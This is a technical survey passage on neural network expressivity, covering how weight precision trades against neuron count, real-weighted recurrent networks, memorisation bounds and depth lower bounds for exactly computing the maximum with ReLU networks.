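A single multiplication can compute the inner product of a block of bits. For example, the strings 101 and 111 share ones in two positions. If we read the first as the decimal number 101 and the second, in reverse, as 111, their product is 11,211, and its middle digit is 2, the number of shared ones. The network does the same in a base larger than n, so that no digit carries into the next. It divides the input into k blocks, multiplies within each block and adds the k products. The middle digit of the total is the number of shared ones in the whole input, and the last bit of that number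 is the answer.

To read that bit, the network extracts the binary digits of the total one at a time, starting with the most significant. Each neuron subtracts the digits already found and checks whether the next one is 1. This takes about (n/k)·log₂ n neurons, and the multiplications take another 4k. When k is about √(n log n), the network has on the order of √(n log n) neurons in all. For two strings of 10,000 bits, the construction uses 365 blocks and 1,852 neurons.

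The network produces the digits one after another, so its depth also grows like √(n log n). The same paper's survey of related work describes the ReLU lower bound as one for constant depth, but the paper states the bound elsewhere without this restriction. If the bound holds only at constant depth, the comparison with ReLU networks is between networks of different depths. A variant of the construction needs fewer neurons than any constant fraction of n at any depth that grows without limit, however slowly, but not at constant depth.

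The network also needs extreme precision. In the example with 10,000 bits, the sum of the products can be 770 bits long. The error estimate in the proof requires h to be roughly 2^(−1,200). The products are multiplied by h², so the first layer's outputs must be correct to about 2,400 binary places.

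## Can more precise weights replace neurons?

The sigmoid network for the inner product used few neurons but needed thousands of binary places. ReLU networks can also use precision in place of neurons. With long enough weights, O(2^(n/2)) ReLU neurons can compute any Boolean function of n bits, although most such functions need about 2^n/n gates in an ordinary circuit. The network still contains just as much information, because the digits of its weights store the truth table.

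### A truth table in the weights

Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every function of n bits needs about 2^n/n gates if each gate has a constant number of inputs. Lupanov showed in the 1950s that this many gates are also enough. *The Effect of Weight Precision on the Neuron Count* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2024) shows how to go below this bound with ReLU neurons that also have a constant number of inputs.

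Their network cuts the truth table into rows and stores each row as one number. The first half of the input selects a row, and the second half selects a digit in that row. For example, let f be 1 when a four-bit string is a prime number in binary.

| First two bits | Numbers in the row | Primes | Row in binary | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 to 3 | 2, 3 | 1100 | 12 |
| 01 | 4 to 7 | 5, 7 | 1010 | 10 |
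| 10 | 8 to 11 | 11 | 1000 | 8 |
| 11 | 12 to 15 | 13 | 0010 | 2 |

Read from right to left, the digits in the second row are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 and correspond to the inputs 4, 5, 6 and 7. On input 0101, which is five, the first half selects the stored number 10 and the second half selects the digit worth 2. That digit is 1, which means five is prime.

To select the row, let p be the number that the first half of the input spells, and let T₀, T₁, … be the stored numbers. The network computes

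T = [p = 0]·T₀ + [p = 1]·T₁ + [p = 2]·T₂ + …

and adds one term at a time, so that no neuron needs many inputs. Each Tₖ is the weight of a single connection. Three ReLU neurons can test whether p = k, because p is an integer and

[p = k] = ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1).

The network then reads the binary digits of T from highest to lowest, subtracting the place value of each 1 it finds, as the inner product network did. This method is called bit extraction. For T = 10, comparing with 8 gives 1 and leaves 2, comparing with 4 gives 0, comparing with 2 gives 1 and leaves 0, and comparing with 1 gives 0. Since T is an integer, the two-ReLU gadget for threshold gates makes each comparison exact. The network keeps only the digit whose position matches the second half of the input.

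(A common variant, which *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes, starts from a fraction t. It reads the first digit B after the binary point and continues with 2t − B.)

For n = 20, the truth table has about a million entries, and Shannon's bound is about 52,000 gates. The network stores the table as 1,024 rows of 1,024 digits. The construction above needs five neurons per row and eight per digit position, or about 13,000 in all. For n = 40, it needs 14 million neurons, compared with 27 billion gates. But at n = 20 each stored number has up to 1,024 bits, so the 1,024 stored numbers together still hold all the table's million bits.

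The number of gates can be a misleading measure of size for ordinary circuits too. Dančík showed in 1996 that O(2^(n/2)) gates can compute every function if gates may have any number of inputs. His circuits have on the order of 2^n wires, and the pattern of wires encodes the truth table. The networks of He and Papakonstantinou have only O(2^(n/2)) wires, so long weights here reduce the number of wires rather than the number of gates.

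### Charging for every bit

To account for this, He and Papakonstantinou define the precision size of a network as the total number of bits in its weights. A weight p/q in lowest terms costs

⌈log₂(|p| + 1)⌉ + ⌈log₂(|q| + 1)⌉

bits, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The weight 3/4 costs 2 + 3 = 5 bits, and the weight 1 costs 2.

By this measure the truth-table network is a poor choice, because its stored numbers alone take about 2^n bits, n times Shannon's bound. Copying Lupanov's circuit gate by gate gives a ReLU network with more neurons but short weights, and its precision size is O(2^n/n). He and Papakonstantinou prove that almost every function needs a precision size above 2^n/n, so O(2^n/n) is the best possible up to a constant factor.

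The proof counts networks. Let t = 2^n/n. Every connection costs at least one bit, so a network of precision size t has at most t connections and at most t neurons. There are 2^t ways to fill in t bits, and dividing them among the weights adds only another factor of the form c^t for some constant c. The wiring allows more variety, since each connection has up to about t² possible pairs of endpoints. But many of these choices describe the same network, with the connections in another order or the neurons renumbered. Without the repetitions, fewer than t^t networks remain when n is large. Since log₂ t = n − log₂ n,

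t^t = 2^(t·log₂ t) = 2^(2^n · (1 − (log₂ n)/n)).

There are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, so these networks can compute only a vanishing fraction of them.

2^n/n bits of weights can be enough for a table with 2^n entries because the wiring contains the rest of the information. It takes about n bits to specify which of t neurons a connection comes from, and precision size doesn't include those bits.

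The theorem concerns the hardest functions. For an easier function, the smallest precision size may differ from the smallest circuit size, but by at most a polynomial factor, because a Boolean circuit can carry out the network's arithmetic.

### Weights that take exponential time to find

The algorithm that constructs the truth-table network takes time 2^(O(n)) because it evaluates f on every input. He and Papakonstantinou show that a faster algorithm can't use precision in the same way. If a polynomial-time algorithm constructs the network for each input length, the networks decide exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

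Such networks can solve every problem in P because a polynomial-time algorithm can print circuits for the problem and replace the gates with ReLU neurons. Conversely, they can solve only problems in P. A polynomial-time algorithm can print only polynomially many bits, so the network has polynomial size and its weights have polynomial length. An ordinary algorithm can then evaluate the network in polynomial time, by the argument that put polynomial-depth ReLU networks in P/poly. It needs no advice because it can print the weights itself.

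As before, the argument fails if neurons can multiply. Schönhage showed in 1979 that a machine able to multiply numbers of any length in one step can solve, in polynomial time, some problems as hard as any in PSPACE (the problems solvable with polynomial memory).

He and Papakonstantinou conclude that high precision cannot "non-trivially" reduce the number of neurons when a polynomial-time algorithm writes the network. This is true only if polynomial savings count as trivial. For example, Koiran's selection function takes about √n ReLU neurons with √n-bit weights but about n/log n neurons with O(log n)-bit weights, and both networks are easy to write down.

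### One weight for every input length

A truth-table network handles only one input length, so a longer input needs a new network with longer weights. A recurrent network, whose connections can form loops, handles inputs of every length with a fixed set of neurons. It reads the input one bit at a time and updates all its neurons at every step. If one of its weights is a real number with infinitely many digits, that weight can contain advice for all input lengths.

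In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) proved that recurrent networks with a fixed number of neurons and real-valued weights can solve exactly the problems in P/poly in polynomial time. Given exponential time, these networks can solve every decision problem, including those that no algorithm can solve. Each neuron outputs its total input, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

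Their construction encodes any circuit family C₁, C₂, C₃, … as one infinite string of digits. An 8 separates one circuit from the next, a 6 starts a new layer, and a 0 starts a gate. The next two digits specify the gate's type (42 for AND, 44 for OR, 22 for NOT), followed by one digit for each node in the layer below, 4 if it feeds into the gate and 2 if it doesn't. For example, 022242 is a NOT gate connected to the second of three nodes. Reading the string as a base-9 fraction gives a single weight between 0 and 1.

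For an input of length n, a subnetwork of 16 neurons shifts the digits of this weight to the left, one at a time, and counts the 8s until it reaches Cₙ. The weight stores each circuit in reverse order, and the subnetwork restores the original order. Another subnetwork, with fewer than a thousand neurons, then simulates Cₙ on the input. If the circuits have size S(n), the whole computation takes on the order of n·S(n)² steps.

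The code uses only even digits so that the network can read them reliably. A number that starts with 2 lies between 2/9 and 3/9, and one that starts with 4 lies between 4/9 and 5/9. A continuous activation can rise from 0 to 1 in the gaps between these ranges, so a few neurons with weights of constant size can identify the first digit exactly.

Although the weight has infinitely many digits, a computation of T steps depends on only the first O(T) of them. Each step, like a layer in a feedforward network, magnifies errors by at most a constant factor, so O(T) digits are enough to offset this growth over T steps. We can unroll the network into T copies, one per step, each working with O(T)-bit numbers. The result is a Boolean circuit of size O(T³), which is why polynomial-time networks can't compute anything outside P/poly.

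So the extra power comes from digits that may be impossible to compute, and a single irrational weight is enough to obtain it. With only rational weights, recurrent networks are equivalent to ordinary computers, and in polynomial time they solve exactly the problems in P. Even with real weights, they are unlikely to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. If they could, NP would be inside P/poly, and the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level.

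Probably no physical device could work like this. Siegelmann and Sontag compare the weights to physical constants such as resistances, which affect a system even if nobody can measure them exactly. They add that small enough errors do no harm. But the tolerable error shrinks exponentially with the running time, and real devices have noise that doesn't shrink. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) reports that analogue noise reduces the power of such networks to that of finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) or less.

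### Length is not the same as information

A weight can have many digits but contain little information. The fraction 1/3, for example, has infinitely many binary digits, but a very short program can print them all. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, measure weights by a form of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description from which a program can reconstruct an object. A weight contains at most f(n) bits of information if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute its first n digits from f(n) bits.

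Their main theorem is that, for a wide range of bounds f, recurrent networks whose weights contain O(f(n)) bits of information can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary polynomial-time algorithms can solve with O(f(n)) bits of advice. The table shows some special cases, along with results for other kinds of weights.

| Weights of the recurrent network | Problems it can solve in polynomial time |
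|---|---|
| Integers | those that finite automata can solve |
| Rational numbers, or real numbers with digits computable in polynomial time | P |
| Real numbers with O(log n) bits of information | P with O(log n) bits of advice |
| Real numbers with digits computable by any algorithm | the part of P/poly that algorithms can solve |
| All real numbers | P/poly |

The fourth row shows that a network can solve problems outside P even if its weights are computable. Computing the weights may take far more than polynomial time, so they can store results that the network could not have computed itself. The weights of the truth-table network also store such results, but for a single input length.

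There are infinitely many distinct levels between P and P/poly. For example, networks whose weights have O(log² n) bits of information can solve problems that networks with O(log n) bits cannot. To prove this, Balcázar and colleagues take an infinite random sequence, which has no description much shorter than itself, and insert zeros so that the first n positions contain only about log² n of the random digits. A network with the resulting sequence as its weight can look up the digit at any position. If a network with O(log n) bits of information could do the same, those bits would be a short description of about log² n random digits, which is impossible. Cabessa and Strozecki extend the hierarchy to networks whose weights change over time and to networks that make random choices with real-valued probabilities.

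(He and Papakonstantinou call their paper the first formal work on weight precision, to the best of their knowledge. For recurrent networks, at least, Balcázar and colleagues were 27 years earlier.)

### Memorising N points with √N parameters

A similar exchange is possible when the inputs are points in space and the network only has to give the right label at N of them. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that a ReLU network of width 12 and depth about √N can do this with about √N parameters (non-zero weights), up to logarithmic factors. The points must lie at least a distance δ apart and within a distance r of the origin. Some such condition is necessary, because Sontag showed that some sets of N points require a number of parameters that grows in proportion to N.

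The network projects the points onto a line and scales them so that neighbours are at least 2 apart. It then divides them, in order, into about √(N log N) groups of √(N/log N) points. For each group, the weights contain two long integers, one made of the rounded positions of its points and the other of their labels. Given an input, the network selects the two integers for the right group and extracts the positions one by one. When a position matches the input, the network outputs the corresponding label.

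This is the truth-table construction, except that the network must also store the points' positions. A truth table doesn't need to store positions because it has an entry for every input, so a digit's place determines which input it belongs to. The positions can take up most of the space. For a million points in ten dimensions, with r = 1 and δ = 0.01, there are about 4,500 groups of 224 points. Each position takes up to 53 bits, so the integer for a group's positions has about 12,000 bits, compared with 224 bits for its labels if there are two classes.

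Vardi and colleagues also proved that fewer parameters always require longer weights. With W parameters of B bits each, about W(B + log W) bits describe the whole network, including its wiring. Since N points have 2^N possible labellings with two classes, this number must be at least of order N. Networks with N^(1−ε) parameters therefore need about N^ε bits per weight, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, and a version of the construction achieves this up to logarithmic factors. For a million points, ignoring constants and logarithms, the options include:

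| Parameters | Bits per weight |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 32,000 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |

More precise weights can reduce the number of parameters a ReLU network needs to memorise N points, but not below the order of √N. This limit follows from Goldberg and Jerrum's 1995 result that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W parameters is O(W²), even with arbitrary real weights.

Bit extraction is subject to this limit because reading long numbers takes many layers. The last bit of an m-bit number changes every time the number increases by 1, so the output of a network that extracts it must switch between 0 and 1 about 2^m times. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth but no faster. According to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), a network of depth L with W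 parameters can extract the last bit only if m is at most of order L·log(W/L). A network of depth at most L therefore needs N/L parameters to memorise N points, up to logarithmic factors.

These bounds also answer two questions that He and Papakonstantinou left open, at least for neurons with a constant number of inputs. They asked whether any lower bound on the number of neurons holds when precision is unlimited, and whether a shallower network could do the same job. A truth table labels N = 2^n points, so some functions need on the order of 2^(n/2) connections. If each neuron has a constant number of inputs, these functions also need on the order of 2^(n/2) neurons, so the construction is optimal up to a constant factor. A network with that many connections must have depth at least of order 2^(n/2)/n to compute every function, so it can't be much shallower. Neurons with many inputs might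 still do better, because the bounds apply to the number of connections rather than the number of neurons.

Continuous functions follow a similar rule. *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* credits Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk with the observation that networks differ only in how they use a fixed total number of bits, with either more weights or more bits per weight.

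### Memorising with a margin for error

A network that memorises points exactly may give a different label to an input right next to one of them. Robust memorisation requires every input within some radius of a data point to get that point's label. The radius must be less than half the smallest distance between points with different labels, since larger balls around those points would overlap. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) expresses the radius as a fraction ρ of this limit. For N points in d dimensions, it proves that the following sizes are enough, ignoring constants, logarithms and the d weights needed to read the input.

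| Robustness ratio ρ | Parameters | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1/(5N√d) | √N | √N |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | N · d^(1/4) · √ρ | 1/(d^(1/4) · √ρ) |
| from there to 1 | N · d² · ρ⁴ | N |

In the first row, robustness requires nothing extra. The network projects the points into about log N dimensions and lays a grid of unit cubes over them. It numbers the cubes and memorises a label for each occupied cube using the construction of Vardi and colleagues. This works if every ball lies inside one cube. After scaling, the balls have radius 1/(4N), so it is enough to keep each centre at least 1/(3N) from the walls. In each direction, each point rules out a fraction 2/(3N) of the possible grid shifts, so N points rule out at most two thirds, and a suitable shift remains.

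But the first row covers only tiny perturbations, up to ρ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a million points in 100 dimensions. For larger balls, there may be no single shift that works for all the points, so Kim and colleagues memorise them in several groups, each with its own shift. More groups mean more parameters and shorter weights. At ρ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the formulas give about 14,000 parameters of 71 bits each. The total is still about N bits, and by the counting bound, networks with so few parameters can't use substantially shorter weights. In this range, a ReLU network may mislabel a fraction of each ball, because its output can't jump at the walls of the cubes. This fraction can be made arbitrarily small, and adding threshold neurons removes the errors entirely.

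Larger margins also require wider networks. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) shows that the width must grow with log N to keep the radius fixed as N increases, whereas a constant width is enough without robustness. Kim and colleagues prove that for some datasets the first hidden layer needs at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) neurons, no matter how precise the weights are.

For N = d + 1, their dataset consists of the origin, which has one label, and the d unit vectors along the axes, which have the other. If the first layer has m neurons and m is less than d, there are nonzero vectors that can be added to any input without changing any neuron's weighted sum. At least one of the unit vectors is within √(m/d) of such a vector. If ρ is greater than √(m/d), the ball of radius ρ around that unit vector therefore contains an input that produces the same first-layer output as the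 origin, so later layers can't give the two different labels. With d = 100 and ρ = 1/2, the first layer needs at least 25 neurons.

The total number of parameters needed for large margins is less clear. At ρ = 1/2 and with more points than dimensions, the lower bound is of order d² + √N, while the best known construction uses about N·d² parameters. Nobody knows whether weights with more bits could reduce the parameter count well below N in this range, as they do for smaller margins.

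## How many layers does exact real-valued output need?

Nobody has proved that an explicit Boolean function needs more than constant depth in threshold circuits of polynomial size. When a network must output an exact real number, such proofs exist, and some are short. They use a quantity, such as the number of linear pieces in the output, that each layer can increase only by a limited factor. But all of them restrict either the width or the weights. Without these restrictions, ReLU networks with two hidden layers can represent every function that deeper ones can.

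### A tent map composed with itself

The simplest example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. The tent map m rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Two ReLU neurons compute it on this interval:

m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

Since m rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, applying any function to m(x) produces two copies of that function's graph, the second mirrored. Each further composition with m therefore doubles the number of linear pieces.

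| Times applied (k) | Graph | Pieces | Values at x = 0, 1/8, 2/8, …, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/\` | 2 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0 |
| 2 | `/\/\` | 4 | 0, 1/2, 1, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 1, 1/2, 0 |
| 3 | `/\/\/\/\` | 8 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |

A network of depth k + 1 with two neurons in each hidden layer computes the k-fold composition, which has 2^k pieces.

Shallow networks can't produce that many pieces unless they are very wide. Adding two functions with p and q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, and applying ReLU at most doubles the number, because it bends each piece at most once. By induction, a network of width w and depth d with one real input has at most (2w)^(d−1) pieces. Such a network therefore needs width at least ½ · 2^(k/(d−1)) to compute the k-fold composition.

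For k = 100, the deep network has 201 neurons. A network of depth 3 needs a width of at least 2^49, or about 6 × 10^14, but at depth 11 the bound is only 512. The deep network is exponentially smaller only if the two depths are far apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version in which a network with depth and size O(L²) computes a function that no network of depth L with at most 2^L neurons can approximate closely.

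Allowing approximation doesn't help much because one straight line can't closely match many teeth. Telgarsky considers N points on a line with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. A function with t linear pieces, rounded to 0 or 1, mislabels at least a fraction (N − 4t)/(3N) of them. The 20-fold composition labels 2^20 such points correctly with 41 neurons. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has at most 40,000 pieces, so it mislabels at least 28% of them.

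However, this depends on receiving x as a single number. If the network receives the binary digits of x separately, the function becomes easy, because the k-fold composition only depends on the digits from the k-th onwards. For k = 3 and x = 0.b₁b₂b₃b₄… in binary,

m(m(m(x))) = m(0.b₃b₄b₅…),

so two hidden neurons are enough. The deep network needs its layers to remove the leading digits one by one. (The composition also has slopes of 2^k, which a bound on the Lipschitz constant would rule out.)

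### Products of square roots

Krishnan and Mossel found a function for which depth matters even when the inputs are bits. Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be the primes 2, 3, 5, …, and let P(x) be the product of √pᵢ over all positions i where xᵢ = 1. For three bits, its values are:

| x | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(x) | 1 | √2 | √3 | √5 | √6 | √10 | √15 | √30 |

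A deep network can build the product one factor at a time. It starts with a₁ = 1 and computes

aᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(aᵢ − M·xᵢ) + ReLU(aᵢ·√pᵢ − M·(1 − xᵢ)),

where M is at least as large as any value of P. If xᵢ = 0, the second term is zero and the first passes on aᵢ unchanged. If xᵢ = 1, the first term is zero and the second multiplies aᵢ by √pᵢ. Krishnan and Mossel take M = (√pₙ)ⁿ, which is about 11.18 for n = 3. On the input 101, the network computes:

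| i | xᵢ | First term | Second term | aᵢ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(1 − 11.18) = 0 | ReLU(1.414) = 1.414 | √2 |
| 2 | 0 | ReLU(1.414) = 1.414 | ReLU(2.449 − 11.18) = 0 | √2 |
| 3 | 1 | ReLU(1.414 − 11.18) = 0 | ReLU(3.162) = 3.162 | √10 |

Each layer has two neurons, and the next layer adds their outputs in its weighted sums. One more neuron adds the last pair, so the depth is n + 1 and the width is 2. This count assumes that layer i can read xᵢ directly from the input. If each layer could read only the layer below it, up to n − 1 extra neurons per layer would have to carry the remaining bits.

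The lower bound comes from counting paths through the network. For a fixed input, every ReLU neuron either passes on its weighted sum or outputs 0. The output is therefore a sum over paths that start at an input or a bias and end at the output neuron. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active and it starts at a bias or at an input bit equal to 1, and contributes 0 otherwise. The input only determines which products enter the sum, so if the network has T paths, each of its 2^n outputs is the sum of some subset of the same T real numbers.

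This limits the rational dimension of the outputs, which is the largest number of them that satisfy no linear relation with rational coefficients (except the one with all coefficients 0). For example, √2 and √8 have rational dimension 1, since √8 = 2√2, while 1 and √2 have dimension 2. Sums of subsets of T numbers have rational dimension at most T.

The values of P have the largest possible rational dimension, 2^n, by a theorem that Besicovitch proved in 1940. For the primes 2 and 3, suppose that

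a + b√2 + c√3 + d√6 = 0

with rational coefficients. If c and d are not both zero, we can solve for √3 and write it as r + s√2, with r and s rational. Squaring gives 3 = r² + 2s² + 2rs√2. Since √2 is irrational, r or s must be zero, so 3 is either 2s² or r², and neither is possible for a rational number. Hence c = d = 0, and then a = b = 0 as well. The same argument with √5 shows that the eight values for n = 3 are also independent.

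A network that computes P exactly therefore needs at least 2^n paths. In a depth-2 network with n inputs and w hidden neurons, each hidden neuron lies on n + 1 paths, one from each input and one from its own bias, and the output neuron's bias adds one more path. So (n + 1)w + 1 must be at least 2^n, which requires at least two hidden neurons for n = 3 and at least 49,933 for n = 20.

In general, a network with width w ≥ n and depth d has O(w^d) paths, so

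w^d = Ω(2^n).

Networks of polynomial width therefore need depth at least of order n/log n. If w is smaller than n, there are only about n·w^(d−1) paths, so a network of constant width needs depth proportional to n. The construction with depth n + 1 is optimal up to a constant factor.

The proof allows arbitrary real weights and doesn't rely on any unproven assumption. For networks with a Boolean output, even a much weaker result of this kind would imply new lower bounds against threshold circuits.

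### What happens with finite precision

The lower bound for P applies only to networks that compute P exactly. A network with rational weights outputs a rational number for every bit string, so it can't compute P exactly at any depth. The theorem therefore doesn't separate deep networks from shallow ones when every weight has finitely many bits.

It also does not carry over to approximations. Krishnan and Mossel note that TC0 circuits of size polynomial in n and N can compute the first N bits of P(x). One way is to add logarithms and then exponentiate the sum. For the input 101, the circuit adds ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.3466 and ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.8047, then approximates e^1.1513 ≈ 3.162 with the first terms of a Taylor series. Threshold circuits of constant depth can do both steps. A constant-depth network of polynomial size can therefore output P(x) with an error of 2^(−n) or even 2^(−n^10).

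Using the primes instead of their square roots removes the difficulty. The outputs for n = 3 would then be 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that TC0 circuits can multiply n integers exactly, so a constant-depth ReLU network can compute all the bits of the product and sum them, weighted by powers of two.

Krishnan and Mossel suggest looking for a function whose outputs stay far from every low-dimensional space even after rounding to polynomially many bits. Such a function would give lower bounds for bounded-precision networks, but proving that it has this property would be as hard as proving new lower bounds for threshold circuits.

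### The maximum with restricted weights

The tent map and the product function show that extra layers can save width. Another question is whether some functions need many layers, however wide the network is, if the output must be exact for all real inputs. The rest of this section gives the number of hidden layers, which is one less than the depth, to match the literature on this question.

The maximum of n numbers is the natural test case. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that every continuous piecewise-linear function of n variables can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of n + 1 affine functions. So if a given number of hidden layers is enough to compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers, it is enough to compute all these functions.

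One hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers, because max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). Repeatedly taking maxima in pairs gives the maximum of n numbers in ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that fewer layers are not enough.

Haase, Hertrich and Loho (2023), in *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks*, proved the conjecture for networks with integer weights. They represent the maximum of several linear functions by the polytope whose corners are the functions' coefficient vectors. For max(0, x₁, x₂), this is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding two functions corresponds to adding their polytopes, that is, taking all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. Taking the maximum of two functions corresponds to taking the convex hull of the union of their polytopes.

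The case of three numbers shows how the proof works. A ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer corresponds to a line segment between two points with integer coordinates. A network with one hidden layer therefore computes the difference between two functions whose polygons, A and B, are sums of such segments. We can cut these polygons into parallelograms with integer corners. Each parallelogram has an integer area, so twice the area of A or B is even.

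If the network computes max(0, x₁, x₂), then the triangle plus A must equal B. Twice the area of a sum of two polygons S and A is

2·area(S) + 2·V(S, A) + 2·area(A),

where V(S, A), their mixed area, is an integer when the corners have integer coordinates. For the triangle, 2·area(S) is 1, so the total is odd. But twice the area of B is even, so one hidden layer is not enough.

In higher dimensions, Haase and colleagues multiply the n-dimensional volume by n!, which makes it an integer for every polytope with integer corners. If a polytope comes from a network with k hidden layers, all its faces of dimension at least 2^k have even normalised volume. The simplex for the maximum of n + 1 numbers has normalised volume 1, so k hidden layers can't compute the maximum of 2^k + 1 numbers.

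The argument doesn't extend to fractional weights, because it doesn't rule out an integer network that computes twice the maximum, and halving that network's output weights would give the maximum itself. It doesn't rule out such a network because doubling the triangle quadruples its normalised area, which makes the area even.

Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth*, handled some fractional weights by replacing 2 with another prime p. If every weight is an integer divided by a power of N, and p does not divide N, then the maximum of n numbers needs at least ⌈log_p n⌉ hidden layers. Clearing the denominators multiplies the function, and therefore the simplex's volume, by powers of N. The volume is still not divisible by p, whereas the volumes that a shallow integer network can produce are all divisible by p.

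Decimal fractions have denominators that are powers of 10, so we can take p = 3, and computing the maximum of n numbers requires at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ hidden layers. This bound also covers binary fractions, and therefore the floating-point numbers that computers use for weights. For any N ≥ 3, the bound is at least of order ln n / ln ln N, so for any fixed N the required depth grows without limit as n increases.

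### Fewer layers than conjectured

Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved the conjecture for unrestricted weights by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers instead of three. Their formula is

½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄),

where, for example,

- P₁ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄)),
- Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄),
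- R₁₃ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₃, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄).

P₂ is P₁ with x₁ and x₂ swapped. P₃ and P₄ are P₁ and P₂ with the pair x₁, x₂ exchanged for the pair x₃, x₄. The other R terms replace x₁ + x₃ with the sum of the pair in their subscript. Each term needs only two hidden layers. In P₁, for instance, the first layer computes max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) and max(x₁, x₄), and the second compares the first maximum with the sum of the other two.

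For the numbers 5, 1, 3, 2 and 0, the formula gives

½(10 + 6 + 8 + 7 + 6 − 8 − 7 − 6 − 6) = 5.

Whenever x₁ is the largest number, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other terms cancel.

This identity can replace four of the numbers in a larger maximum with one ordinary number and one sum of two pairwise maxima. The first hidden layer can compute all such sums at once, which reduces a maximum of 3^k + 2 numbers to one of 3^(k−1) + 2. For n ≥ 4, the maximum of n numbers therefore needs at most ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers. All the weights are binary fractions, so Averkov and colleagues' lower bound applies, and this depth is within one layer of it. For a thousand numbers, networks with binary-fraction weights need at least seven hidden layers, and eight are enough, compared with ten for the tournament.

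In July 2026, Rueß, Averkov and colleagues used a computer search to find ReLU networks with two hidden layers that compute the maximum of up to twelve numbers (*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*). Three months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs (*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*). So every continuous piecewise-linear function has an exact ReLU network with two hidden layers, and rational weights suffice if the function's coefficients are rational.

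One of their two proofs uses blocks of the form

max(one linear function, a sum of pairwise maxima),

which two hidden layers can compute. A sum of these blocks, with plus or minus signs, equals n! times the maximum of n numbers, apart from terms that involve maxima of fewer numbers. Induction takes care of those terms, and dividing by n! gives the maximum. Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop this proof and formalised it in the Lean proof language.

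The table summarises the number of hidden layers needed for the maximum of n numbers at unlimited width.

| Weights | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | ⌈log₂ n⌉ | ⌈log₂ n⌉ |
| Binary or decimal fractions (n ≥ 4) | ⌈log₃ n⌉ | ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 |
| All rational or real numbers (n ≥ 3) | 2 | 2 |

### The price of two hidden layers

The networks with two hidden layers need a larger common denominator for their weights as n grows. The bound of Averkov and colleagues requires every prime p with p² < n to divide this denominator. For a hundred numbers, these primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. For a million numbers, they are all the primes below 1,000, whose product has about 1,380 bits. The common denominator therefore needs on the order of √n bits, and Brunck and colleagues show that polynomially many are enough. Individual weights could need fewer bits, because different primes can appear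 in the denominators of different weights.

The exact denominators are known only for small n. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, asks which multiples of the maximum a network with two hidden layers and integer weights can compute. For six numbers, the smallest such multiple is twice the maximum. For seven, it is either twice or six times, and nobody knows which. If it is twice, weights that are binary fractions are enough to compute the maximum of seven numbers.

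Width is a bigger concern than depth. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gives an explicit network for the maximum of n numbers, with O(n²) neurons in the first hidden layer and 2^(O(n log n)) in the second. For six numbers, the layers have 22 and 315,872 neurons. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) reduces these to 17 and 41. But the tournament needs only a number of neurons proportional to n, so additional layers may still greatly reduce the width.

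As with the product of square roots, approximating the maximum of n numbers is easier than computing it exactly. With integer weights, exact computation needs depth of order log n, but Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2023) showed in *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* that O(log log n) layers are enough for an approximation.

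## What do very large weights and extra layers add at constant depth?

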